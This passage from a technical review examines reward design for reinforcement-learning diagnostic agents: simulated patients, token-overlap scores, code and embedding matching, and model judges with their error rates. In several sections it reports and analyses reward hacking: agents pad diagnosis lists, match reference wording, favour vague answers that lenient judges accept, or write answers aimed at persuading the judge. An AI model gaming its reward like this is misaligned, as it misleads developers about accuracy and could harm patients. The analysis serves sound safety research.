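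Wrong labels also do more harm when the simulator is given the diagnosis. If the hospital recorded "muscle strain" for the man with the torn aorta, DiagGym would probably generate a normal CT report to match. The agent would then see evidence for the wrong diagnosis and be rewarded for accepting it. MedAction could at worst withhold the scan.

The simulator can also leak the answer when a test request is vague. Hua and colleagues publish a rollout about a 96-year-old woman with a growth on her eyelid. The agent's first list of ten diagnoses omits the correct one, Kaposi sarcoma. Among other tests, the agent requests PCR, a method for detecting genetic material, without naming a target. A real laboratory would have to ask what to look for, but the simulator returns a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the agent then gives the correct diagnosis. Training on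 such replies does little to teach an agent which virus to test for.

An agent might also learn patterns specific to the simulator, such as the wording it uses for important findings. If DiagAgent relied mainly on such patterns, its lead over other models should disappear when the test results are real. Qiu and colleagues tested it on case reports, outpatient notes and synthetic cases from outside MIMIC. DiagAgent had the highest overall accuracy in complete work-ups, but DiagGym also generated the test results for these, so the scores can't show whether the lead would hold with real results.

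The other evaluation is more informative because it uses recorded results. The model receives the work-up so far and has to name either the next test or the diagnosis. On MIMIC-IV cases, DiagAgent's diagnosis was right 87.9% of the time, against 78.9% for the next best model, so what it learned from simulated results carries over to real ones from the same hospital. Its choice of test matched the record 68.5% of the time, against 28.6% for the next best. On case reports, DiagAgent had almost no lead. It chose a suitable test in 51.98% of cases, against 51.82% for Llama 3.3, which had no such training, and it scored 88.9% for diagnosis, against 88.6% for Baichuan-M1. It still led in choosing tests on the outpatient notes (60% against 53%) and the synthetic cases (86% against 70%).

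The lists of acceptable tests came from different kinds of document, so the sources are hard to compare. Still, much of DiagAgent's large lead on MIMIC-IV probably reflects what one Boston hospital tends to order. Hua and colleagues also tested DiagAgent on their pathology cases, where its final diagnosis was right 36.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 45.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, both larger general models. They didn't test the model DiagAgent was trained from, so it isn't clear whether the training helped.

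### Patients who withhold, forget or mislead

Simulating a patient's answers raises a similar problem, because a language model given the full case tends to be too helpful. Liévin and colleagues note that earlier simulated patients were mostly cooperative, whereas real patients play down symptoms, hide medicines and resist advice. Their 57,000 generated scenarios cover routine consultations, cases where the agent must uncover hidden information, and deliberately difficult or unsafe encounters. Each patient has a personality profile. The woman with swollen lips scores 100 for agreeableness and 25 for extraversion, which makes her polite but terse.

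Gao and colleagues also add errors to patients' replies and test results. They use 36 patient personas from PatientSim, an earlier simulator. The personas vary in personality, language ability, confusion and recall of medical history. There are seven kinds of patient error and three kinds of test error. A patient with kidney pain might say the pain is in the stomach, or a high white cell count might come back as normal. During training, each patient reply has a 30% chance of an error and each test result a 10% chance. The program creates patient errors by adding an instruction to the simulated patient's prompt, and test errors by altering the finding according to a fixed rule.

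Training with these errors raised accuracy from 25.4% to 31.4% on case reports and from 31.8% to 37.8% on AgentClinic. It made no real difference on a synthetic dataset of 49 diseases, where accuracy was already about 94%. The AgentClinic gain was 12 of 201 cases, so it could be partly chance. The experiment suggests that training with unreliable patients helps, but because the test cases contained no added errors, it doesn't measure how well the agent copes with such patients.

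Gao and colleagues chose the error rates without tuning them or checking them against clinical data, and the errors occur at random. Real patients' errors often have a cause. Someone who drinks heavily, for example, may hide it in every answer. An agent can overcome random errors by asking again, but that won't help much with a patient who consistently hides something. Gao and colleagues also used different language models as the patient in training and in testing, to keep the agent from adapting to one simulator's style. This was sensible, and DiagAgent's complete work-ups lacked it, but all the patients were still language models.

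None of these simulated patients gets sicker while the agent decides what to do. Gao and colleagues assume that the disease stays the same throughout a rollout, and delays can't harm the patient in DiagGym either. In one of Qiu and colleagues' published rollouts, a woman has a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and unstable circulation. The agent orders a pregnancy test and an ultrasound and makes the correct diagnosis, but it never calls for resuscitation or a surgeon. Treatment was outside the agent's task, and the simulated patient's condition could not worsen without it.

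Gao and colleagues also left out PatientSim's "highly confused" persona, because such a patient can't communicate. This makes training easier, but it excludes a group that the Michigan pneumonia cases showed to be at high risk of misdiagnosis. A doctor seeing such a patient would turn to relatives, old records and a physical examination, and an agent trained only on patients who can answer gets little practice at this.

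## Scoring a diagnosis by shared words

Once the agent commits to a diagnosis, a program has to compare its answer with the reference diagnosis. The simplest programs look only at the text. They normalize both names, usually by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If A is the set of tokens in the answer and T the set in the reference, the usual scores are:

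- Exact match = 1 if the normalized names are identical, and 0 otherwise.
- Token precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|, the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference.
- Token recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|, the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the answer.
- Token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2|A ∩ T| / (|A| + |T|).
- Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ T| / |A ∪ T|, the shared tokens divided by all the different tokens in the two names.

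*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines exact match and F1 in this way as rewards for agents that search for answers. Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two scores always rank the answers to a case in the same order. Recall can rank them differently, which matters when an agent names several diseases.

These scores take almost no compute, even over 100,000 rollouts, and the same answer always gets the same score. They use no grading model, so the agent can't raise its score with persuasive writing. All of them except exact match give partial credit, which helps GRPO on hard cases where no rollout is fully right.

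But normalization can remove an important part of a diagnosis. A widely used script from the SQuAD reading benchmark also deletes "a", "an" and "the", which turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis".

### The diagnosis term in Deep-DxSearch

Zheng and colleagues score their agent's final answer with this formula, before an adjustment for how it searched:

diagnosis term = 0.2 + 0.6 × similarity

A perfect match scores 0.8, and an answer that shares nothing with the reference scores 0.2. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of 0. If the diagnosis term were the whole reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel the two constants among well-formatted answers, and the similarity would determine which rollouts the algorithm reinforces.

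Zheng and colleagues don't fully define the similarity. They describe it as token-level and identical to the one they use for scoring searches, which is recall, the fraction of the reference's tokens that the agent matched. The search score is the cube root of that fraction, and it isn't clear whether the diagnosis term also uses the cube root. The README of the project's code repository, *Deep-DxSearch*, indicates that a rule computes the reward and receives the reference as a list of diseases, but it doesn't include a formula.

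The examples below assume plain recall over whole words, without the root. With the root, partial matches would score higher. For example, a diagnosis of the wrong type of diabetes would get about 0.75 instead of 0.65.

| Reference diagnosis | Agent's answer | How they differ | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Diagnosis term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes mellitus | Type 1 diabetes mellitus | Different disease | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
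| Myocardial infarction | Heart attack | Same meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Myocardial infarction | Cerebral infarction | A stroke | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Acute aortic dissection | Dissecting aneurysm of the aorta | Older name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Acute aortic dissection | Acute aortic syndrome | Broader term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Left femoral neck fracture | Right femoral neck fracture | Wrong side | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
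| Small cell lung cancer | Non-small cell lung cancer | Negation | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hyperthyroidism | Hypothyroidism | Opposite, whole words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Hyperthyroidism | Hypothyroidism | Opposite, word pieces | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

(The table counts "non-small" as two words and splits the thyroid names into "hyper" or "hypo", "thyroid" and "ism". Real tokenizers may split them differently.)

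The two answers that mean the same as the reference get the lowest possible score, and nearly all the wrong ones score higher. "Non-small cell lung cancer" scores as high as the correct "small cell lung cancer" because recall does not penalize the extra "non", although doctors treat the two cancers differently. With whole words, confusing an underactive thyroid with an overactive one scores no better than any other mistake. With word pieces, it scores 0.6, although the usual treatment for an underactive thyroid would make an overactive one worse.

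Suppose the reference is "myocardial infarction", and two of four rollouts answer "heart attack" while the other two answer "cerebral infarction". The diagnosis term is 0.2 for each "heart attack" and 0.5 for each "cerebral infarction". Without other reward terms, the correct answers get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1. This continues until a rollout happens to say "myocardial infarction". GRPO then favours that wording and still penalises "heart attack". The agent therefore learns the vocabulary of its references as well as any medicine it learns.

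Learning the vocabulary also helps in testing, where Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy with a stricter rule. It accepts an answer that is identical to the reference or adds only certain kinds of words, such as "acute", "bilateral" or "stage 4". This rule catches the diabetes and fracture mistakes. But it rejects "fatty liver" for "hepatic steatosis" unless the source taxonomy links them, and it rejects "haemophilia" for "hemophilia". It would also accept "malignant pleural effusion" for "pleural effusion", because "malignant" is a permitted addition, even though the longer name implies cancer.

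Deep-DxSearch's first diagnosis was correct in 42.2% of common-disease cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-4o. Some of that lead could come from matching the references' wording, because GPT-4o was not trained on them.

Some evidence also suggests that overlap overstates accuracy on medical text. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about health records. Its overlap score counted a response as correct if it contained at least half of the expected answer's tokens. One system scored 9.6% on this measure but 1.2% according to a model judge. The responses often repeated words from the question without answering it. The test was small and the judge could be wrong too, but one would expect this kind of error from a recall-based score.

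### When listing many diseases pays

For the man with the torn aorta, Deep-DxSearch could use all five of its permitted answers and give "myocardial infarction, pulmonary embolism, acute aortic dissection, acid reflux, pericarditis". If the program pools all the words, recall is 1 and the diagnosis term is 0.8, the same as for the dissection alone. An extra disease can never lower recall, so training on recall does not discourage an agent from filling every slot.

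Pooling words across a list of diagnoses can give full recall even when every diagnosis is wrong. For a patient with a pulmonary embolism, the list "pulmonary hypertension, air embolism" contains both words of the reference.

F1 penalizes the extra words. The list of five contains ten words, three of them from the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 3 / (10 + 3) = 0.46. Listing several diseases can still raise the average score when the agent is unsure. If all disease names have the same length and share no words, a list of n diseases that includes the right one has an F1 of 2 / (n + 1). Naming one disease with a 50% chance of being right gives an average F1 of 0.5. Adding a second with a 30% chance raises the average to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53, but if the second has only a 20% chance, the average falls to 0.47. In general, adding a second disease raises the average if it is more than half as likely as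 the first.

Search agents outside medicine respond to such incentives. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a reward based on exact match led its model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, and that using F1 fixed this. A strict exact match would score those answers 0, so the check was presumably looser. F1 also seems to encourage slightly longer answers than strict matching. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average answer length of 2.85 with an F1 reward and 2.42 with exact match.

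### Synonyms, codes and word weights

A developer can give the program a list of accepted names for each disease and keep the best score over the list, as *PiCA* (2026) does for general questions with several acceptable answers. With "heart attack" on the list, exact match works for that case. Token F1 benefits less, because a wrong answer can share a word with an added name. For example, adding "overactive thyroid" as a synonym for hyperthyroidism raises the score of the wrong answer "underactive thyroid" from 0 to 0.5. The list also covers only the names that somebody thought to include.

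Another remedy is to convert both names to codes before comparing them. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained small models to answer medical exam questions in free text. Part of their reward is F1 over identifiers from the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary in which "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have the same identifier. Synonyms therefore match when the software converts both names correctly. On a labelled clinical sample, their conversion software found 67% of the concepts, and 78% of those it reported were right. If its misses were independent, it would recognize both names in a pair of synonyms about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

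Tanna and Jindal's 3.8-billion-parameter model answered 59.2% of questions correctly when trained with this identifier score as the main reward, plus a small penalty for repetition. Replacing the identifier score with a model judge gave 66.7%, and mixing the two gave 70.0%, compared with 68.0% for supervised fine-tuning. The test had 500 questions, and the mixture's small leads over the judge alone and over fine-tuning were not statistically significant. Tanna and Jindal call their accuracy measure exact match, but their average token F1 was only about 0.2. Under the standard formulas, average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate, because every exact match has an F1 of 1. They probably counted answers that merely contain the reference, so these accuracies are weak evidence of precise diagnosis.

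Giving partial credit for similar codes also brings back the problem of near misses. *DeepICD-R1*, which trains models to predict ICD-10 codes from admission notes, rewards partial overlap with the reference codes. In ICD-10, type 1 diabetes is E10 and type 2 is E11. In the US version, codes for a broken right or left hip can differ by a single digit. Requiring identical codes avoids this problem but removes the partial credit.

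Weighting rare words more heavily doesn't reliably favor the words that separate two diseases, because those words are often common. Search engines use such weights, and so does the disease lookup tool in Deep-DxSearch, though its reward doesn't. Suppose that among 16,000 disease names, "type" occurs in 1,500, "2" in 500, "diabetes" in 60 and "mellitus" in 50. The lookup tool's formula would give these words weights of about 2.4, 3.5, 5.6 and 5.8. If the reference is "type 2 diabetes mellitus", the answer "type 1 diabetes mellitus" would then have a weighted recall of 0.80, up from 0.75 without weights, because the one word it gets wrong has a fairly low weight. The same problem would arise with "left", "right" and "non".

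A rule written for medicine would work better. It could give a score of 0 whenever the two names differ in type, side or negation, or contain opposite prefixes such as "hyper" and "hypo". Someone with medical knowledge would have to write and maintain it.

### Whether rough credit helps early in training

The best argument for token overlap is that a rough signal is better than none when every rollout is wrong. Suppose a patient has type 2 diabetes, and early in training two rollouts answer "type 1 diabetes mellitus" and two answer "hyperthyroidism". Token overlap pushes the agent toward diabetes, while exact match scores all four answers the same and gives the agent nothing to learn from. Later, when some rollouts say "type 2", they score 0.8 against 0.65 for "type 1", so GRPO reinforces them. The partial credit does no lasting harm in this example because a fully correct answer still scores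 higher than a nearly correct one.

The most direct evidence comes from Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They used GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer general questions by searching Wikipedia, and changed only the reward: exact match, F1, or F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for well-formatted answers. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds. At the same training length, the model trained with exact match scored lowest for every seed, even when scored by exact match. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also found F1 better than exact match, in a single comparison using a larger model.

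Xu and colleagues found the opposite with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the larger model, average accuracy was 0.391 with an F1 reward and 0.422 with exact match. They trained with proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO. In the F1 runs, a missing answer scored 0, the same as a wrong one, and the model increasingly stopped answering. When they subtracted 0.1 for a missing search and 0.1 for a missing answer, accuracy with F1 rose to 0.429. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse even without a minimum score, and what triggers it is still unclear. The 0.2 that Deep-DxSearch gives for any well-formatted diagnosis probably protects against the collapse, but it also rewards wrong answers.

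On balance, partial credit seems to help small models as long as something discourages non-answers. But these experiments used the same reward throughout training, so they don't test a switch from overlap to a stricter score. They also used general questions, whereas in diagnosis two similarly worded answers can be different diseases with different treatments. In their ablations, Zheng and colleagues removed the retrieval rewards or parts of the search system but kept the overlap score, so the results don't isolate its effect. Their agent did become more accurate under the strict test rule, so the rough reward at least didn't prevent learning.

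The case for continuing to reward word overlap late in training is weaker. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training had stalled until its developers restored a usable signal. The agent's F1 then improved, but it still answered from memory when it should have searched, and ignored much of what it found, because better guessing was enough to raise the score. A diagnostic agent could likewise raise its score by learning which disease names are common in its training records.

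Partial credit can also depend on meaning rather than shared words. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), a model judge rates how closely two diagnoses match.

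## Scoring a diagnosis by meaning and by rank

To match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", a program must compare their meanings. Developers do this with disease codes, embeddings, a medical knowledge graph, or a second language model that acts as a judge. The choice matters because these methods count different wrong answers as nearly right, and training moves the agent toward whatever the program scores as close to the reference diagnosis.

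### Codes, embeddings and knowledge graphs

In the international version of ICD-10, "aortic dissection" and "dissecting aneurysm of the aorta" both have the code I71.0, so a program that compares codes gives the older name full credit. But I71.0 covers a dissection in any part of the aorta. A tear in the ascending aorta usually needs emergency surgery, whereas doctors treat many tears further down with drugs, and an agent trained on this code gets no extra reward for telling them apart. If the program gives partial credit for matching the first three characters, it also rewards "aortic aneurysm", which is in the same category. But bacterial and viral meningitis are G00 and A87, in different chapters, so an agent that confuses them scores no better than one that names an unrelated condition.

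Orphanet has separate entries for groups of disorders, single disorders and subtypes. If the reference is a disorder and the agent correctly names the subtype, a strict comparison scores the more precise answer 0. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) notes a similar problem in evaluation, where the agreement measure kappa treats two synonymous or closely related diagnoses as a complete disagreement.

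An embedding model turns each disease name into a list of numbers, or vector, and tends to give names with similar uses nearby vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Synonyms tend to score high, but so do diseases that come up in the same contexts, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Any cutoff low enough to accept every synonym may also accept some of these pairs. Embeddings seem better suited to finding candidate matches, which is how Zheng and colleagues use them when they look up codes.

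If the cosine itself were the reward, GRPO would also magnify trivial differences. Four wrong diagnoses with similarities of 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 would get advantages from −1.34 to +1.34.

A knowledge graph stores medical concepts and the links between them, and a program can count the links on the shortest path between two diseases. If it follows only "is a kind of" links, a subtype is one step from its parent, so when the reference diagnosis is "aortic dissection", "type A dissection" can score higher than "aortic aneurysm". But steps differ in clinical importance. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are only two steps apart, through "diabetes mellitus". If the program also follows "causes" links, high blood pressure is one step from stroke, so an answer of "high blood pressure" for a stroke patient is scored as nearly correct.

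Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues, in *Brittleness and Promise*, used a graph differently. They trained language models to judge whether a path through the Unified Medical Language System leads to the correct diagnosis for a given patient. They tried five ways of posing the task and eight ways of training, with three open models. Some of the models became good at judging paths, but this skill carried over only weakly to summarizing diagnoses and answering medical questions. (Hsu and colleagues also use a graph, but to reward the choice of tests.)

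### A language model as judge

DiagAgent's diagnosis reward comes from a model judge. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, compares the agent's diagnosis with the reference and outputs "Correct" or "Wrong", scored as 1 or 0. Qiu and colleagues instruct it to accept other names for the same disease, ignore anything the agent wrote about causes or treatment, and accept answers that add complications to the right diagnosis. The last rule is sensible for "aortic dissection with bleeding around the heart". But the instructions don't define a complication, so "aortic dissection, heart attack and pulmonary embolism" might pass too. They also don't specify whether to accept a broader term such as "acute aortic syndrome".

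Hua and colleagues use a stricter judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which must decide whether each candidate is the same as the reference. They found that such a judge favors vague diagnoses, because these fit many diseases. To counter this, they show the judge the differential diagnosis from the original case report, which lists similar diseases that turned out to be wrong. If the agent's answer fits most of that list, the judge must reject it. For example, "B-cell lymphoma" fits follicular lymphoma, but it also fits nearly all the diseases a pathologist would want to distinguish from it. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a list. When Hua and colleagues measured accuracy after training, they told the judges to accept "a close approximation" as well, so the reported accuracy uses a looser definition of a correct diagnosis than the reward did.

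A judge can also give grades. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from text and images, the judge labels each diagnosis exact, acceptable or unmatched and gives it 0 to 3 points under a rubric written for the case. Only the reference diagnosis and its true synonyms can count as exact. Grades allow partial credit, but people agree on them less than on right or wrong. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians graded the same 80 outputs on a five-step scale from exact to dangerous. They gave the same grade to 71.25% of the outputs, and agreement rose to 91.25% when the five grades were merged into right and wrong.

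Judges also take a lot of compute. Hua and colleagues ran theirs on four of their eight GPUs, and training took 40 hours. A 7-billion-parameter judge nearly halved the compute needed for judging, but it made severe counting errors and wrong judgments.

### What judge errors do to the reward

Suppose the agent's diagnosis is right with probability p. The judge wrongly accepts a share a of the wrong answers (false positives) and wrongly rejects a share b of the right ones (false negatives). A right answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one earns 1 with probability a, so:

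expected reward = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

The factor 1 − a − b is called Youden's index, or J. If a and b are the same for every agent and J is positive, the expected reward rises linearly with p, so a more accurate agent always has a higher expected reward. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, J is 0.75. An agent that is right 40% of the time then receives an average reward of 0.40, and one that is right 60% of the time receives 0.55. The errors shrink the gap between the two agents from 0.20 to 0.15 but don't change which one ranks higher.

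GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is then J divided by that standard deviation. The table applies this formula to the same judge.

| Chance that the agent is right | Advantage gap, perfect judge | Advantage gap, a = 0.10 and b = 0.15 | Share of rewarded answers that are right |
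|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 2% | 7.1 | 2.4 | 15% |

Judge errors therefore harm training most on hard cases. When the agent is right one time in ten, about half of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training still favors right answers on average, because the judge rewards 85% of them and only 10% of wrong ones.

According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, random errors only slow learning as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the agent stops learning, and below 0 it gets worse. Their experiments with a small model on programming tasks showed the same turning point. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find this somewhat optimistic, because random errors also lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for drifting from the original model, both of which are common. False positives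 seem to do more harm than false negatives. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

All this assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on how the agent words its answer. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of wrong answers that name a specific disease, and 60% of wrong answers that give only a broad category. An agent that is right half the time and otherwise names a specific wrong disease gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475. An agent that is right only 35% of the time and otherwise gives a broad category gets 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.705. The less accurate agent gets the higher reward, so training would push the more accurate one toward vague answers or, at the extreme, toward answers written to get the judge to accept them.

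Some of Hua and colleagues' results look like this kind of error. Three judges scored the first differential diagnosis from each of nine models on 110 English pathology cases, counting a list as correct if it included the reference diagnosis. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 | Judge: Qwen2.5-Max | Judge: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagAgent-14B | 65.5% | 53.6% | 44.5% |
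| Hua and colleagues' 7B agent | 60.9% | 68.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.7% | 43.6% | 41.8% |

DiagAgent ranked first of the nine models with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and seventh with GPT-5, where its score was 21 points, or 23 cases, lower. The two Qwen models scored almost the same with all three judges, so GPT-5 wasn't simply stricter with every model. The difference seems to come from something about DiagAgent's answers, perhaps how broad they are. It isn't clear which judge is most accurate, because the human expert reviewed only ten of the English cases.

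### How well judges agree with physicians

The largest comparison is *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Ten physicians and nine language models judged 19,000 short answers to 3,800 questions from a set of medical flashcards. The questions cover general clinical knowledge, and only some concern diagnosis. The agreement figures come from a core set of 200 questions whose answers all ten physicians rated.

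| Study | What they judged | Judge and physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 100 diagnoses, three physicians each | 100% agreement with the majority | 92.7% agreement with the majority, on average |
| Hua and colleagues | 50 pathology cases, one expert | Kappa 0.72 for the differential, 0.65 for the final diagnosis | Not measured |
| *MedEvoEval* | 80 outputs, two physicians | 86.25% and 90.00% agreement | 91.25% agreement |
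| Philipp and colleagues | 200 questions with five answers each | Kappa from 0.33 to 0.69 for nine judges | Kappa 0.71 between one physician and the consensus of the rest |

The best model judges agree with physicians about as well as another physician would. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models ranked answers on 300 diagnoses from real hospital cases. Its rankings were closer to the expert panels' than a second human panel's were, although the second panel scored only 30 cases. The jury's rank correlation with the experts was 0.68 for the diagnosis and 0.52 for the differential.

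However, physicians often disagree with one another on complex tasks, which limits how closely a judge can match them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between judges and experts of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as checking documentation, but only 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, including diagnosis. On the complex tasks, physicians agreed with one another no better than judges agreed with experts. Hua and colleagues' lower kappa for the final diagnosis probably has a similar cause, since the final diagnosis requires finer distinctions between closely related diseases.

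Qiu and colleagues reported no errors in 100 cases, but the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%. More importantly, the physicians checked GPT-4o, which was used to measure accuracy after training, and not Qwen2.5-72B, which supplied the reward.

An agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, and the evidence points to leniency. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four model judges decided whether each of 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. One clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%. All four judges approved 14 to 32 percentage points more than the stricter clinician, but only one was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Outside medicine, Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones,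 for a J of only 0.50.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence, because judges can make the same mistakes. *MedDialBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations, reports a kappa of 0.882 between its judge and another language model on 220 cases. Its human check covered 28 dialogues. Combining judges helped little in Philipp and colleagues' study, where the best five-model vote raised kappa by 0.001 over the best single judge.

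Judges may also favor answers from their own model or model family. Of the five judges that rated their own answers, four accepted them more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 points. This could matter for Qiu and colleagues and for Hua and colleagues, who both used a Qwen judge to train Qwen agents. But the fifth judge was a Qwen model, and it accepted its own answers less often than judges from other families did. GRPO also compares rollouts from a single agent, so a bias that applied equally to all of them would partly cancel out. Accepting more wrong answers would still lower J, though.

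Physicians sometimes decline to judge an answer, more often when the question is difficult. The typical physician in Philipp and colleagues' study abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall, and the best model never abstained. When a model like these is the judge in training, it gives a 1 or 0 even where a specialist would say that the answer can't be scored.

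### Rewarding a high place on the list

DiagAgent gives one final diagnosis, but a clinician often wants a ranked list. Hua and colleagues reward the agent for placing the reference diagnosis high on a short list. If it is in position i on a list of n diseases:

reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

If the reference diagnosis isn't on the list, the reward is 0. The temperature τ controls how quickly the reward falls with position.

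| Position of the reference diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only disease listed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of two | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| First of five | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Second of five | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Third of five | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Hua and colleagues use 0.8 when the agent has only the opening information and 1.5 once it has test results. Extra diseases listed below a correct first choice lower the score less at 0.8 than at 1.5. This lets the agent keep more possibilities open early on and should push it to commit once it has the results.

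The formula may not reward a differential diagnosis at all. The rewards for the positions in any list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the listed diseases' probabilities and can't exceed the highest of them. Suppose the agent gives three diseases probabilities of 40%, 30% and 10%. Naming only the first earns 0.40 on average, while listing all three earns 0.36 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.33 at 1.5. At either temperature, the agent does best by naming a single disease.

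GRPO may change this because it removes the scale of the rewards within each case. Suppose two of four rollouts name only one disease and the other two list five, with the same disease first. If that disease is right, the rewards at 1.5 are 1, 1, 0.50 and 0.50, and the short answers get an advantage of +1. If the reference diagnosis is instead third on the long lists, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.13 and 0.13, and the long lists get the same +1. Training then favors long lists overall whenever the reference is more often in places two to five than in first place. This is common for a weak agent on hard cases and could explain why the trained agents still listed more than seven diseases on average.

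Hua and colleagues compared four rewards on 386 cases, using a 7-billion-parameter agent.

| Diagnosis reward | Reference in the first list | Final diagnosis right | Average length of the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match anywhere on the list, otherwise 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 with test results | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

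With the 0-or-1 reward, the agent's lists were close to the limit of ten diagnoses. The version that changes temperature produced shorter lists and got the final diagnosis right 6.8 percentage points more often, or in about 26 more cases. Neither fixed temperature did much better than the 0-or-1 reward on the final diagnosis, so the gain seems to come from changing the temperature. This is a little surprising, and some of the gain may be luck because the comparison has only one result for each reward. The two versions that start at a temperature of 0.8 also differ in the length of their first lists (8.66 and 7.39), although the reward for those lists is the same, so training on the later stage apparently affected the earlier one.

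Hua and colleagues incorrectly describe their 0-or-1 reward as the limit of the formula as the temperature τ approaches zero. In that limit, first place earns 1 and every other place earns 0, whereas their reward gives 1 for any place. No temperature produces their reward, because the formula's values always add up to 1 across the list, while theirs add up to the length of the list. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over a reward that doesn't penalize extra guesses. It doesn't include a reward for first place only, which is closer to what DiagAgent uses and would have been a harder test.

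Lists also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 3% of incorrect diseases, independently of one another, it will find a false match in 26% of ten-disease lists that don't contain the reference, compared with 3% of single wrong diagnoses.

### Checking a judge before training

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the agent's own outputs, at the start and at the end of training. For a diagnostic agent, a check could go like this:

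1. Write down what counts as a match, including rules for broader terms, subtypes, complications, the side of the body and lists. Give the physicians and the judge the same rules.
2. Run the untrained agent on several hundred training cases and collect its answers. Add near misses written by hand, such as the wrong type of diabetes, because the agent may not produce these until later.
3. Ask two physicians to label each answer without seeing the judge's decision, and a third to settle disagreements. Record how often the first two agree, since this limits what one can expect of the judge.
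4. Calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, with their uncertainty. If the judge accepts none of 50 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could still be 7%. If it accepts 15 of 300, the rate is probably between 3% and 8%.
5. Compare the error rates for broad and specific answers, short and long ones, and common and rare diseases. Reword some answers without changing their meaning and see whether the decision changes. If the rates differ widely, revise the judge's instructions and test it on new answers.
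6. Look at the hardest cases on which the agent sometimes succeeds. Most rewarded answers are right only if a(1 − p) is smaller than (1 − b)p. For a case that the agent solves one time in ten, with b = 0.15, the false-positive rate has to be below about 9%.
7. Repeat the physician check on fresh answers during training, and measure the final accuracy with a judge from a different model family.

The repeat check matters because the agent's answers change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, 39% of the criteria it newly credited were credited wrongly, and this later rose to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

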